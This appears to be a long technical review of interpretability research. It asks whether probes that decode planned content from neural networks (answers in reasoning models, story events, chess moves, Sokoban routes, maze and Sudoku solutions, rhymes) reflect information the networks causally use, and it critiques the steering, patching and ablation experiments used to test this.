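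Stopping early is useful, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the probed information. Boppana and colleagues took the probe's prediction as the answer, so the model's later layers never had to use the decoded answer. This kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on MMLU while saving 68% of the tokens. Scalena and colleagues had the model answer from the shortened text, where it could draw on both the question and the reasoning. Boppana, Scalena, Xu and their colleagues don't report any experiment that changes the decoded answer in the activations, so their readouts haven't been tested causally.

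### Removing the direction for an answer

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, did intervene on activations. They read the answer with the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an activation from an earlier layer as if it came from the final layer. They counted a model as committed when the lens gave the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3. At 61.9% of steps, on average across nine models and seven benchmarks, this measure matched whether the text had already stated the answer.

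The logit lens is especially exposed to the next-word problem, because it measures how strongly an activation favours writing a particular token. Li and colleagues' causal test has the same difficulty. They took the direction d that the output step uses for the answer token and changed the activation to

h − α(h · d)d

After the intervention, the component of h along d is (1 − α)(h · d). Setting α = 1 removes this component, which is the usual ablation of a single direction, and a larger α reverses it. They tried values up to α = 10, where the original component is multiplied by −9, and reported the strength that changed the answer's probability most.

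The intervention changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases, but that figure comes from only 20 questions. The effect also varied with the task and layer. A strong push against the direction for a token should make the model less likely to write that token, whether or not the earlier activation contained a decision. Like other ablations, the method has no target rate.

### Swapping the state before a name

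Han and colleagues tried two interventions on Qwen3.5-4B, both at layer 20. In the first, they shifted the activation by 40% of its length in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for a chosen candidate. As a planned check, they steered towards another candidate at the point where the model gives its answer, which should have changed the answer. It changed none of 400 answers. The intervention did have some effect at positions before wrong candidates, where it changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases. But because it failed the check, it supports no conclusion about whether the model uses the direction that the probe found.

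The second intervention was exploratory. Where the model was about to name candidate B, Han and colleagues replaced the whole activation with one from elsewhere in the same response, just before a mention of candidate C. They compared this with several controls:

| Activation inserted | Next name is C | Next name is B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.998 |
| From before a mention of C | 0.700 | 0.277 |
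| From a random position | 0.086 | 0.524 |
| From before another mention of B | 0.006 | 0.982 |
| Noise of the same size | 0.003 | 0.990 |

The "another mention of B" row covers only the 162 responses that mentioned B again, and the other rows cover 397. The random activation often stopped the model from naming B but rarely made it name C, so general disruption can't explain the 0.700.

Even so, we should expect roughly this result. The activation just before a name must contain what the remaining layers need to write that name, so replacing it with one from just before "C" gives those layers the information for "C". The swap confirms that the model uses this activation to write the next name, but it doesn't isolate a decision, or even a separate representation of the name.

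The final answer changed in 0.5% of the swapped responses (about two of 397), compared with 0.3% (about one) when Han and colleagues did not intervene. They don't report this rate for the random activation. Two changes in 397 responses would put the true rate for this swap below roughly 2%, so the swap evidently rarely changes the answer.

The final answer may still depend on the state at that position. The inserted activation came from the same response, which had a single final answer. If both activations contained a signal for "Cleo", the swap would have preserved that signal, and the answer would have stayed the same even if the model relied on it completely. The model could also use the puzzle and its earlier reasoning to recover after naming an unexpected candidate. Han and colleagues had not decided beforehand how small an effect would count as none, and they don't treat the result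 as evidence that the answer is insensitive to that state.

A better test would insert an activation from another response with the same next name but a different final answer. If the model then gave the other response's answer, the change could not be due to the next name. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a suitable scoring method, which gives each intervention a known target answer and counts how often the model switches to it. DecisionDepth would be a poor place to start, because the final answer is barely readable before a wrong name. Qwen3-8B on MMLU is more promising, since its final letter is readable before it has mentioned any option. But the attention probe there draws on many positions, so the patch would have to cover them too.

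## Do plans for whole passages pass causal tests?

The planned content discussed so far has been a rhyme, a noun or an answer. Probes can also predict properties of a whole response before the model writes it, such as its length or the kind of event that comes next in a story. Few experiments have tested whether models use this information. In the clearest test, which concerned the choice of an animal in a story, the output seldom followed the inserted activation.

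### Six properties predicted from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained probes on the last activation of a prompt to predict six properties of the response:

| Property | What the model has to do | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Follow a general instruction | Number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem | Number of steps |
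| Character | Continue a story with a new animal | Which of four common animals |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain briefly, then choose | Option A to E |
| Answer confidence | Analyse a hard question, then choose | Whether the answer is correct |
| Factual consistency | Discuss a claim, then take a position | Whether the position matches the facts |

The original study trained probes, each a small network with one hidden layer, on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on their base versions. In the chat models, predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones, and the probes beat random guessing on the other four tasks. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal task on Llama-3 8B, their probes reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7, similar to the original result. F1 combines precision and recall, and guessing among four equally common animals would score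 about 0.25.

Dong and colleagues call this response planning. Their definition requires only that a probe can predict a property of the response from the model's activations on the prompt with non-trivial accuracy. The first token of a response doesn't determine any of these properties, so an activation that predicts them must contain information about more than the next token. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on another for the same task, though less well, so they are less likely to have relied on quirks of a single dataset.

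But the prompt may determine the property even if the first token doesn't. Harder maths problems take more steps, so a probe that detects hard problems will predict longer solutions. Dong and colleagues can't rule this out because they compared their probes only with random guessing, not with a predictor that used just the prompt's text. "Answer confidence" is also an odd example of a plan, because its probe predicts whether the answer will be correct, and a model presumably doesn't plan to answer incorrectly.

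Some of the accuracy may also come from activations after the prompt. To enlarge their dataset, the researchers cut responses off a few tokens before the animal's name or the chosen option and added the activations from those points, apparently to the test data as well. In a separate analysis, accuracy on the animal was high at the start of the response, fell in the middle and rose again near the animal's name, where a probe may only be decoding the next word.

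The probes also predicted response length far better than the models did when asked to estimate it. Dong and colleagues suggest that the models have plans they cannot report, but the same gap would appear if the models never used the information that the probes decode. Dong and colleagues did not intervene on that information and left the causal question to future work.

### Swapping the animal

Hanna and Ameisen did intervene, using the animal task. They took 1,000 first sentences from children's stories and asked each model to add one sentence introducing a new animal. Their probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt. Besides Llama-3 8B, the probes did well on Qwen3 8B and 32B, with F1 scores near 0.6, but scored below 0.5 on the other Qwen3 models.

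They then paired each prompt with a second one that had led to a different animal, and replaced the first prompt's last-token activations with the second's at every layer, including any layer a probe had read. The patch also forced the continuation to start with the same word as the second prompt's continuation. If that had any effect on the animal, it should have made the second prompt's animal more likely.

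In every model Hanna and Ameisen patched, fewer than 10% of outputs switched to the donor's animal, and fewer than 30% switched to any other animal. Some of the matches with the donor may be chance, since a disturbed model that picked at random among the three other common animals would match the donor in a third of its changes. Hanna and Ameisen don't report a control intervention that would measure this. Llama-3 8B responded more than the Qwen3 models, so the patch may have had a small real effect on that model.

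The probe can therefore predict the animal from an activation that has little influence on which animal appears. The model can still use the story's first sentence directly, as it can use "fright" for a rhyme, and a probe might succeed just by recovering the story's setting. The model may also have a backup copy of the choice, and Hanna and Ameisen note that a stronger effect might require changing several features together.

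They also doubt that backward planning occurs here. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", the words before "fox" would suit many other animals.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* applied its causal criteria to Gemma 2 2B on MBPP, a collection of short Python programming problems. The model planned some tokens and improvised others, switching between the two on similar problems and even from one token to the next. It also improvised on the rhyme task where Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned, which agrees with Jacopin's failure to change Gemma's rhymes by intervening at the line break. Instruction tuning refined planning that the base model already had. These interventions test whether the model planned a particular upcoming token, so a pass doesn't show that it planned the whole program.

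### The next paragraph

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried two methods of decoding the whole next paragraph from Llama 3.2 3B's activations at a paragraph break. One copied the activations at every layer into a nearly blank prompt and let the model write from there. The other trained a linear map from the activations to a vector that a separate decoder turns into text.

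To score the results, they measured the cosine similarity between embeddings (vectors that summarise a text) of the decoded and real paragraphs:

| Source of the text | Similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt alone | 0.20 |
| Activations copied into the blank prompt | 0.43 |
| Blank prompt plus the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear map and decoder | 0.55 |
| Full original context, written again | 0.82 |

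A judge model placed 76% of the linear map's paragraphs in the same field as the real one or a related field, compared with 43% for copied activations and 4% for the blank prompt. But only 15% of paragraphs from copied activations and 3% from the linear map shared details with some supporting facts. When Pochinkov and colleagues tried to decode an outline of the whole document from the end of the prompt, they recovered little beyond its general subject.

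The copied activations scored no better than the five-token row, which suggests that the activation may contain only the paragraph's opening words. The model could write those words into the blank prompt and continue from them, producing a paragraph on roughly the right subject.

Pochinkov and colleagues also mixed activations from two runs. In both, the model wrote a paragraph about cleaning a house, then one about either kidney disease or monster trucks. They combined the lower layers from one run with the upper layers from the other, and found that layers 25 to 35 of 42 most influenced the topic of the new text. Like the transplants in *Future Lens*, this intervention used a different prompt from the original. A test of whether the model uses these signals would patch activations in the original prompt, which names the topic, and check whether a model told to write about monster trucks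 wrote about kidney disease instead. Pochinkov and colleagues leave the causal role of these signals open.

Text decoded from Gemma 2 9B's activations resembled the second paragraph much more at the paragraph break than before it. Across 20 pairs of topics, its average similarity to that paragraph was 0.12 for tokens before the break and 0.48 at the break.

### Paths a model does not take

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided probes because a probe may learn the task itself. They trained a compressor that assigns each set of activations one of a limited number of codes, and then measured the mutual information between two codes A and B:

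I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

This is zero when A and B are independent, and increases the more you can infer about one from the other. A summarises all the prompt's activations below the last layer, and B summarises the last-layer activation that the model uses to produce a later token.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small transformers on two artificial tasks. On strings from an invented grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. When the task was to find a path through a graph from a list of its links, the mutual information stayed high, and on short paths it was higher for the second intermediate point than for the first. They suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal. By this measure, the planning horizon depends on the task.

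Each graph also contained two correct paths and a decoy. When a model with ordinary training wrote one correct path, its prompt activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct path as with the decoy. The ratio was 1.45 on longer paths. The decoy is a good control because its links are also in the prompt, so activations that only recorded the prompt should not share more information with the unused correct path than with the decoy.

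However, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report no intervention in these analyses, and mutual information, like a probe's accuracy, is observational. A model's later activations depend on its prompt whether or not it plans, so mutual information can't distinguish a path chosen in advance from one worked out step by step. The model may also retain the unused path as a by-product of its search and never use that information again.

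### Events in a story

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, come closest to testing a plan for a long passage. They gave four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters the prompt "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. Another model, gpt-6-sol, marked the main events, meaning passages that significantly change the state of the story. Minor actions and description didn't count. It then gave each event one or more of three labels:

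- internal, for a change within a character, such as a decision or discovery;
- social, for a change between characters, such as a new alliance or conflict;
- world-state, for a change in the outside world, such as an injury or a lost object.

This produced 23,355 events, about 12 per story. Three people checked a sample of 30 stories and, by majority vote, accepted 92% of the marked events. They also accepted 29% of the minor actions the researchers had mixed in as difficult controls, so what counts as an event is somewhat unclear.

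At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the labels of the next event, the one after that, and so on. Jung and colleagues scored them by average precision. This ranks all the test positions by the probe's score and, at each true case, takes the share of true cases ranked at or above it, then averages these shares. A constant guess scores the share of events that have the label. The table averages the three labels:

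| Model | Probe, next event | Better text predictor | Constant guess | Events ahead with a clear gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.701 | 0.611 | 0.472 | 1–5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.643 | 0.602 | 0.430 | 1–7 and 9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.754 | 0.673 | 0.473 | 1–9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.656 | 0.575 | 0.466 | 1–4 and 6 |

The two main text predictors used embeddings of the story so far, either as a whole or averaged over chunks. Dong and colleagues lacked this comparison. The probes beat both text predictors only for the next event. From the second event onwards, the probes had no clear advantage, so those events could be predicted about as well from the visible text. For example, a story about two feuding brothers makes further social events likely even if the model has not planned them.

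The advantage for the next event is real but hard to interpret. The average gap between events was only 344 characters, so the model was often about to start writing the event, and the probe may partly be detecting the next few words. Jung and colleagues also acknowledge that a stronger text predictor might eliminate this advantage.

### Steering towards social events

For the intervention, they turned the weights of the next-event social probe into a direction of length one and added a multiple of it to OLMo's activations in layer 27. They did this at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model then wrote. A fixed random direction, perpendicular to the probe's, served as a control. With 100 stories per condition, the average share of social events in a story, in per cent, was:

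| Steering | Strength 16 | Strength 32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 41.0 |
| Towards social | 56.6 | 67.1 |
| Away from social | 15.1 | 8.3 |
| Random direction | 32.9 | 33.2 |

The probe's direction carries something relevant, since it worked both ways and the random direction didn't. But the interventions that worked were very strong. A strength of 1 equals one standard deviation of the activations along the probe's direction at the end of the first event. Strengths of 1 and 2, which are closer to the natural differences that the probe reads, had no detectable effect.

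Steering towards social events also affected other types of event. At strength 16, it lowered the share of internal events by 7 points and of world-state events by 10. An event can have several labels, so a rise in one label's share doesn't force a fall in the others. At strength 32, seven of the 100 stories steered towards social events contained no events.

The same method failed in Gemma 4. Its probe had the largest gain over guessing on social events, but no steering strength could both raise the share of social events when steering toward them and lower it when steering away. At strength 8, steering in either direction made social events rarer and caused most of the stories to degenerate. At strength 16, every steered story was degenerate and had no events.

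Even in OLMo, steering changed only the general mix of events. The intervention began before the first word, so each steered story was new from the start, and steering never changed a particular event that a probe had already predicted. The added direction may simply have made each sentence more about relationships as the model wrote it, much as Cox and colleagues' vector could have acted on each step of the reasoning. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't show that the activation at the end of one event determines the next.

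### Judging success without a target word

An inserted rhyme rarely appears by chance, but 37.5% of OLMo's events were social without any steering, so one social event after a patch is weak evidence that the patch caused it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of ten percentage points in that share at the 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 380 continuations with the patch and 380 without it.

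These tests also require deciding what counts as a match. When gpt-6-sol marked events in the same 30 stories three times, the exact passages it chose agreed with an average F1 of only 0.71. Paragraphs that Llama 3.2 3B rewrote from the full context shared details with supporting facts only 79% of the time, so even a perfect patch probably wouldn't score higher. Length, by contrast, changes under almost any disturbance, so a test would have to move the response towards a specified length.

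In a long output, the model can also recover from a patch at one token. It can still attend to the prompt and everything it has written, so within a few sentences it may return to what it would have written without the patch. Steering at every token prevents this, but then a change in the output no longer shows that the model had stored a plan.

A more direct test would stop a story at the end of an event and replace only the activation at that point with one from a story whose next event was social. The control would use activations from stories whose next event wasn't social, and the annotator would label only the first new event in each continuation. Because the replacement could work just by changing the next word, the researcher should repeat the test with the first few words of the continuation held fixed. If social events still became more common, the activation would have influenced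 the event through more than its opening words.

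## Do networks that play games or solve puzzles use the moves that can be read from them?

In games and puzzles, researchers know which future move a probe should find, and they can check exactly whether an edited plan changed the result. A chess puzzle, for example, has one winning move, whereas a story has no single correct next event. The best evidence from games and puzzles comes from an agent that plays Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. When researchers wrote a detour into the agent's activations, it took the detour in most levels.

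### The present board and the future move

Some well-known experiments on games test whether a model uses its representation of the current board, rather than a plan. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small language model, on lists of Othello moves to predict legal next moves. The model never sees a board, but a probe could recover the position of the pieces from its activations. Editing the activations to match a different board controlled the model's moves in certain situations. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe is enough if it labels each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty. When they edited squares on the represented board, the model predicted moves that the edit had made legal.

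So the model uses the board that these probes decode. But the board summarizes moves that the players have already made, so it is a record of the input rather than planned content. Editing it is like replacing "fright" with "fear" in a couplet. The model can respond correctly to the edit without looking ahead, because the legal moves depend only on the current board. To test a plan, a researcher has to change the represented future move without changing the represented board.

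### A chess move two turns ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for future moves in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a network with a search program that tries out moves. They used the network alone, which takes one board position and gives a probability for each legal move. It has 15 layers and treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own activation.

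In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate from h4. They count these as the first, second and third moves, and wanted to know whether Leela uses the third when it chooses the first. Leela computes each move afresh from the board, so a representation of the third move cannot cause the network to play that move later. It can only influence the first move, and using it that way is closer to backward planning than to forward planning.

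The experiment used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a much weaker network does not. A probe predicted the third move's landing square from the activations at each square and at the first move's landing square. It was 92% accurate after layer 12, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights.

For the patching test, they made a small change to each board, such as removing a pawn, that ruined the winning move but hardly affected the weaker network's choice. They then took the activation at one square in one layer from the run on the changed board and patched it into the run on the original board. They measured the effect on the log odds of the winning move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

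In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For a strict comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle. These averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%. They left out the changed square and the first move's landing square, which both obviously matter.

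A patched activation may also carry information about the missing pawn, so this test doesn't fully separate the future move from the present board. Two attention tests are more specific. In one head, Jenner and colleagues zeroed only the attention weight that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's. This lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights. They also found heads whose attention follows the moves of a rook, bishop or knight. If the third move was a rook move, for example, they stopped the rook heads from attending to the square where the rook would land. Blocking the matching heads lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. The piece isn't on its landing square yet, so the present board alone doesn't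 easily explain this result.

However, the selected puzzles are unusual in that the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The squares match mostly because the player sacrifices a piece there. In the remaining 17% of the selected puzzles, the effects were generally weaker, and zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights did more damage than zeroing the single weight.

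The tests also don't measure a target rate. They show that disrupting the information makes the winning move less likely, but not that Leela switches to a first move that suits a different third move.

### When look-ahead does not decide the move

Probes can also read the opponent's moves from Leela, but Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found no conclusive evidence from patching that the network uses them. Jenner and colleagues had also found little effect from patching the square of the second move, which is the opponent's reply. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter in these puzzles, or that the measure may be unsuitable. If patching disrupted Leela's prediction of the opponent's best reply, Leela would not rate its own first move any lower, so that move's log odds would not fall.

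In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) repeated the main tests on the same network, using Jenner and colleagues' code. They found similar effects on solved puzzles, then tested 8,648 puzzles that Leela gets wrong even though one of its earlier layers favours the right move. The probe for the third move was up to 79% accurate on these puzzles, compared with 90% on solved ones. Patching the third move's square again had an unusually large effect. Zeroing the single attention weight again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In one puzzle, it reduced the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

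Leela therefore uses the future move in these puzzles, but not enough to play the winning first move. A test based only on the moves Leela played would miss this use.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the errors to late layers that favour safe moves over sacrifices. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the right move was still ahead just before Leela's last MLP. When they steered layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

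### Writing a detour into a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, inserted a different future move and checked whether the network followed it, which neither chess study did. They used Sokoban, a game in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets, here four of each on an 8 × 8 grid. A careless push can make the level impossible to solve. They trained the agent by reinforcement learning, without an explicit model of how its moves change the board. Its network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square, and carries these numbers over from one step to the next.

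One linear probe takes a square's 32 numbers and predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto that square, or "never" if it won't. Another predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. These probes did far better than similar ones given the board at or around the square, but that baseline is fairly easy to beat because a small piece of the board rarely shows where a route leads.

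Bush and colleagues then used the probes' weights to steer the network, as Maar and colleagues did for rhymes. To edit a square, they added the probe's weight vector for the chosen direction, or for "never", to the activation at that square.

Bush and colleagues designed levels in which the agent could take either a short or a long route, and others in which it could push a box along either a short or a long route. Including rotations and reflections, they had 200 levels of each type. Without an intervention, the agent chooses the short route. At every step, the researchers added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or box had moved past that point.

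An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length. The success rates, in per cent, are averages over five probes, with the standard deviation of the control in brackets:

| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, control | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, control |
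|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 (32.7) | 56.2 | 31.5 (13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 (36.8) | 72.7 | 30.9 (25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 (37.9) | 80.6 | 4.1 (5.4) |

This result passes the intervention test more completely than most of the language-model results do. Bush and colleagues changed the decoded content at the squares and layers where the probes had found it, and the agent carried out the inserted plan. They marked only the start of the long route, so the agent had to find the rest. In their examples, the probes decoded a new route through the level after four steps. Both routes solve the level, so the board doesn't determine which one the agent takes.

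But the controls succeeded surprisingly often. In layer 3, their success rate averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9, so at least one of the five untrained probes must have worked in well over half the levels. A strong disturbance on the short route may be enough to make the agent avoid it, leaving the long route as the only way to solve the level. The "never" vector might work similarly, by making the squares look blocked, which would change the represented board, as in Othello-GPT, rather than the plan.

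Bush and colleagues also tried the direction vectors alone, without the "never" vectors. Success rates fell, much more for the agent's route than for the box's, so some of the success in the table comes from discouraging the short route. A separate set of 200 levels is better evidence that the directions matter. In these levels, the agent normally pushes a box into the entrance of a corridor that it still needs to enter, and it solves none of them. It solves most of them when given a few idle steps at the start, during which its network can keep computing. Adding only direction vectors also let the agent solve levels that it otherwise failed.

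In these extra tests, the layer 2 vector for the agent's direction worked very well, but the layer 2 vector for the box's direction did no better than the untrained probes. In layer 3, the box vector worked much better than the agent vector. The probes' accuracy varied little between layers, so it did not predict this difference.

Sandmann and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Taufeeque and others as evidence that Sokoban agents use the plans they represent.

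### Mazes and Sudoku

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) reached a more negative conclusion about probes in a different kind of puzzle solver. It examined a network with 27 million parameters that works on a puzzle for up to 16 rounds without writing out intermediate steps. For each cell of the puzzle, the network holds two activations of 512 numbers, a high-level state and a low-level state. It reads its answer from the high-level state and updates the low-level state twice as often. In the maze task, it has to mark a route from start to goal on a 30 × 30 grid.

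Rodrigues and Kang trained linear probes on the model's high-level and low-level states. In the last round, the probes predicted whether the model's route was valid with 95.7% accuracy from the high-level state and 92.1% from the low-level state. In Sudoku, they predicted whether a cell's digit was correct with 82.5% and 83.3% accuracy, respectively.

Always guessing "valid" or "correct" would have scored nearly as well as these probes, because about 93% of the model's maze routes were valid by then and about 82% of its Sudoku cells were correct. Rodrigues and Kang's table of probe scores doesn't include this baseline. Other probes reached about 88% on whether a Sudoku digit broke a rule and almost 99% on whether a maze cell lay on the best route. These scores need a baseline too, because most cells in a maze are off the route.

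They then removed each probe's direction from the activations. On both mazes and Sudoku, this changed the results very little, about as much as removing random directions did.

Interventions on a whole state did much more. The table shows the change in the share of mazes with a valid route, in percentage points, from a starting level of 92% to 94%:

| Intervention | High-level state | Low-level state |
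|---|---|---|
| Set to zero in every round | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Set to zero in one round, largest loss | −38.5 | −4.5 or less |
| Replaced from another maze at step 4 | −0.8 | −43.2 |
| Replaced from another maze at the last step | −26 | −43 to −56 |

Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the low-level state carries the route while the model works on it. But probes decoded properties of the route about equally well from both states, so the probe results did not show which state mattered.

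### How both results can be true

The weak effect of removing a probe's direction is consistent with the strong effect of replacing the state. This network receives the puzzle again at every low-level update, so it can recompute information that has been removed. Setting the entire low-level state to zero in every round lowered performance by only 8.5 points, so removing one direction out of 512 should have little effect. Replacing the state with one from another maze, by contrast, gives the network a complete set of wrong information, which later updates build on.

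Removing a probe's direction may also fail to remove the information. Suppose an activation holds two numbers, x = c + n and y = n. Here c is +1 if a cell is on the route and −1 if it isn't, and n is something unrelated, either 0.4 or −0.4. A probe that computes x − y recovers c perfectly. Removing this direction leaves

x = y = c/2 + n

If later layers only check whether x is positive, they still get the right answer every time, because 0.4 is too small to change the sign of c/2. Replacing both numbers with those from a cell where c is reversed changes the answer every time.

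There is some evidence that the same target can be read from several directions in the real activations. When Rodrigues and Kang retrained their Sudoku probes from different starting points, the directions for the same target had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.71. Removing the 50 most active sparse-autoencoder features reduced valid maze routes by 3.0 points, and removing 50 random ones reduced them by 3.35, so the useful information doesn't seem to be concentrated in a few prominent features either.

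Some of the probes may also have tested for information that the network doesn't need. To draw a route, the network has to represent which cells belong to the route, but it doesn't need a separate signal for whether the finished route is valid.

Rodrigues and Kang describe the whole-state result as a transfer of the intermediate path, but on mazes they measured how often the output stopped being valid, not how often it matched the other maze's route. Probes also read the wall positions from the low-level state with 100% accuracy, so replacing that state may have combined the walls of two mazes as well as their routes.

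The Sudoku results are better evidence of transfer. Replacing the high-level state at step 4 with one from another puzzle lowered cell accuracy from 78.3% to 17.7% and moved the output towards the other puzzle's digits. The output even overwrote some of the original puzzle's given digits. At the last step, accuracy fell to 11.6%, close to the 1 in 9 cells that an unrelated Sudoku solution would match by chance.

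The Sokoban method would test the maze probes more fairly. In mazes with two valid routes, a researcher could add the probe's direction for "on the best route" along the route the model doesn't normally draw and subtract it along the other, leaving the walls unchanged. The target rate would be the share of mazes in which the model drew the route with the added direction.

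## When does an intervention give the wrong verdict?

In the maze network, removing a probe's direction changed almost nothing, while replacing the whole state ruined the route, so the verdict can depend on which intervention is used. An intervention gives a false negative when the output stays the same even though the network uses the content being tested, and a false positive when the output changes as intended even though the network doesn't normally use that content.

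### Six methods that never produced the target word

Jacopin tried six other methods before finding one that made Gemma 2 2B write "around". None of the six made a target word the model's most probable next word.

He first injected the transcoder features that were most active in rhyming prompts, but these represented broad themes, such as the outdoors, instead of particular words. He then looked for features whose output directions resembled the target word's vector. Ranking them by dot product favoured very long output directions, which made the model write garbage at high strengths, while ranking by cosine similarity found features for words with related meanings. Almost no feature was both active at the chosen token and close to the target word. Holding the best candidates at high values across several layers only pushed the model harder towards the same themes.

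In the fifth method, Jacopin added steering vectors computed from the difference between two rhyme families. He tried 120 pairs of families at seven strengths with three samples each, and none of the 2,520 runs produced the target rhyme. In the sixth, he replaced the whole activation with one from a prompt that should lead to the target rhyme. This lowered the natural word's score by 9.72 logits, but the model never wrote the target rhyme.

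Jacopin estimates that the natural word normally leads any target rhyme by about 25 logits. Assuming the patch didn't change the target's logit, it cut that lead to about 15. This raised the target's odds relative to the natural word about 17,000-fold, but the target was still about four million times less likely, so the measured effect is zero if only top words are counted.

The verdict also depends on which layer is patched. Replacing the last token's activation after the final layer would force the model to write the other prompt's next word. Jacopin doesn't say which layer was patched, but the patch must have been at an earlier layer or another token, where the model could still get the original rhyme from the rest of the prompt.

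He blames the failures partly on this scoring. He argues that a feature has a strong effect if it raises a word's probability from about 10⁻⁸ to 0.48, even if the word doesn't come first. That is right in principle, but the figures come from his later method, not from rescoring the six failures. At a probability of 0.48, at most one other word could have ranked higher, so a count of top words might have caught this case anyway. Recording the target's probability in every run would have shown whether the earlier methods had any effect.

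Jacopin also tested the steering method on a fact to check that it worked. Adding the difference between "Germany" and "France" changed "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39.3%, while none of 20 rhyme groups reached 0.5%. He concluded that planning is invisible without transcoder features. However, four of his six failed methods already injected such features, and Maar and colleagues changed rhymes in 23 models with steering vectors. His revised paper limits the claim to the six methods he tried. Some of the null results may also be correct, since his later tests at the line break found no effect on the rhyme.

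### Weakening the rival word

Jacopin's other explanation is that all six methods left the natural rhyme in place. If t and r are the scores of the target and its rival, then

p(target) / p(rival) = exp(t − r)

Injecting the target raises t, and suppressing the rival lowers r. Jacopin's successful method did both, which closes the gap from two sides.

He has little direct evidence that suppression helps. In one Gemma prompt, injection alone changed a head's attention by 0.0035, and adding suppression raised the change to 0.046, about 13 times as much. These figures don't measure the effect on rhymes. In Llama 3.2 1B, 36 of the 47 pairs had no suitable features to suppress, yet the injected word's probability usually peaked at the same token as in the other tests. Suppression probably helps, but injection can have some effect without it.

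Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, give a geometric reason for dealing with the rival. At the last layer, the model scores each word by multiplying the activation by that word's output vector, w. The most efficient way to increase the target's lead is to move along

d = w_target − w_rival

A step of length ε along d increases the target's lead by ε‖d‖. A step of the same length along w_target increases it by only ε‖d‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. If cos θ is negative, the step along w_target reduces the lead.

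Suppose the output vector is (1, 0) for "appear" and (2, 1) for "night". One step along (1, 0) adds 1 to the score of "appear" but 2 to the score of "night". A step of the same length along d, the first vector minus the second, or (−1, −1), lowers both scores, but it lowers "night" by 1.41 more. A researcher who only injects the vector for "appear" could therefore raise the score of the wrong word more.

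### Redundancy and compensation

Suppressing a rival word doesn't help if the model has a second source for the same information, as in the toy network with weights 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose such a network outputs "yes" when 0.6a + 0.4b is above 0.5:

| a | b | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | yes |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | no |

When a = b = 1, setting b to 0 lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.6 but leaves the output at "yes". However, b does decide the output when a is weak. A researcher can detect b's effect by measuring the score instead of the output, or by weakening a before removing b.

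Information can also be spread so widely that no single part has a visible effect. GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, completes "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary", partly by using a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) looked for this signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses training to find a direction along which patching changes the output as intended.

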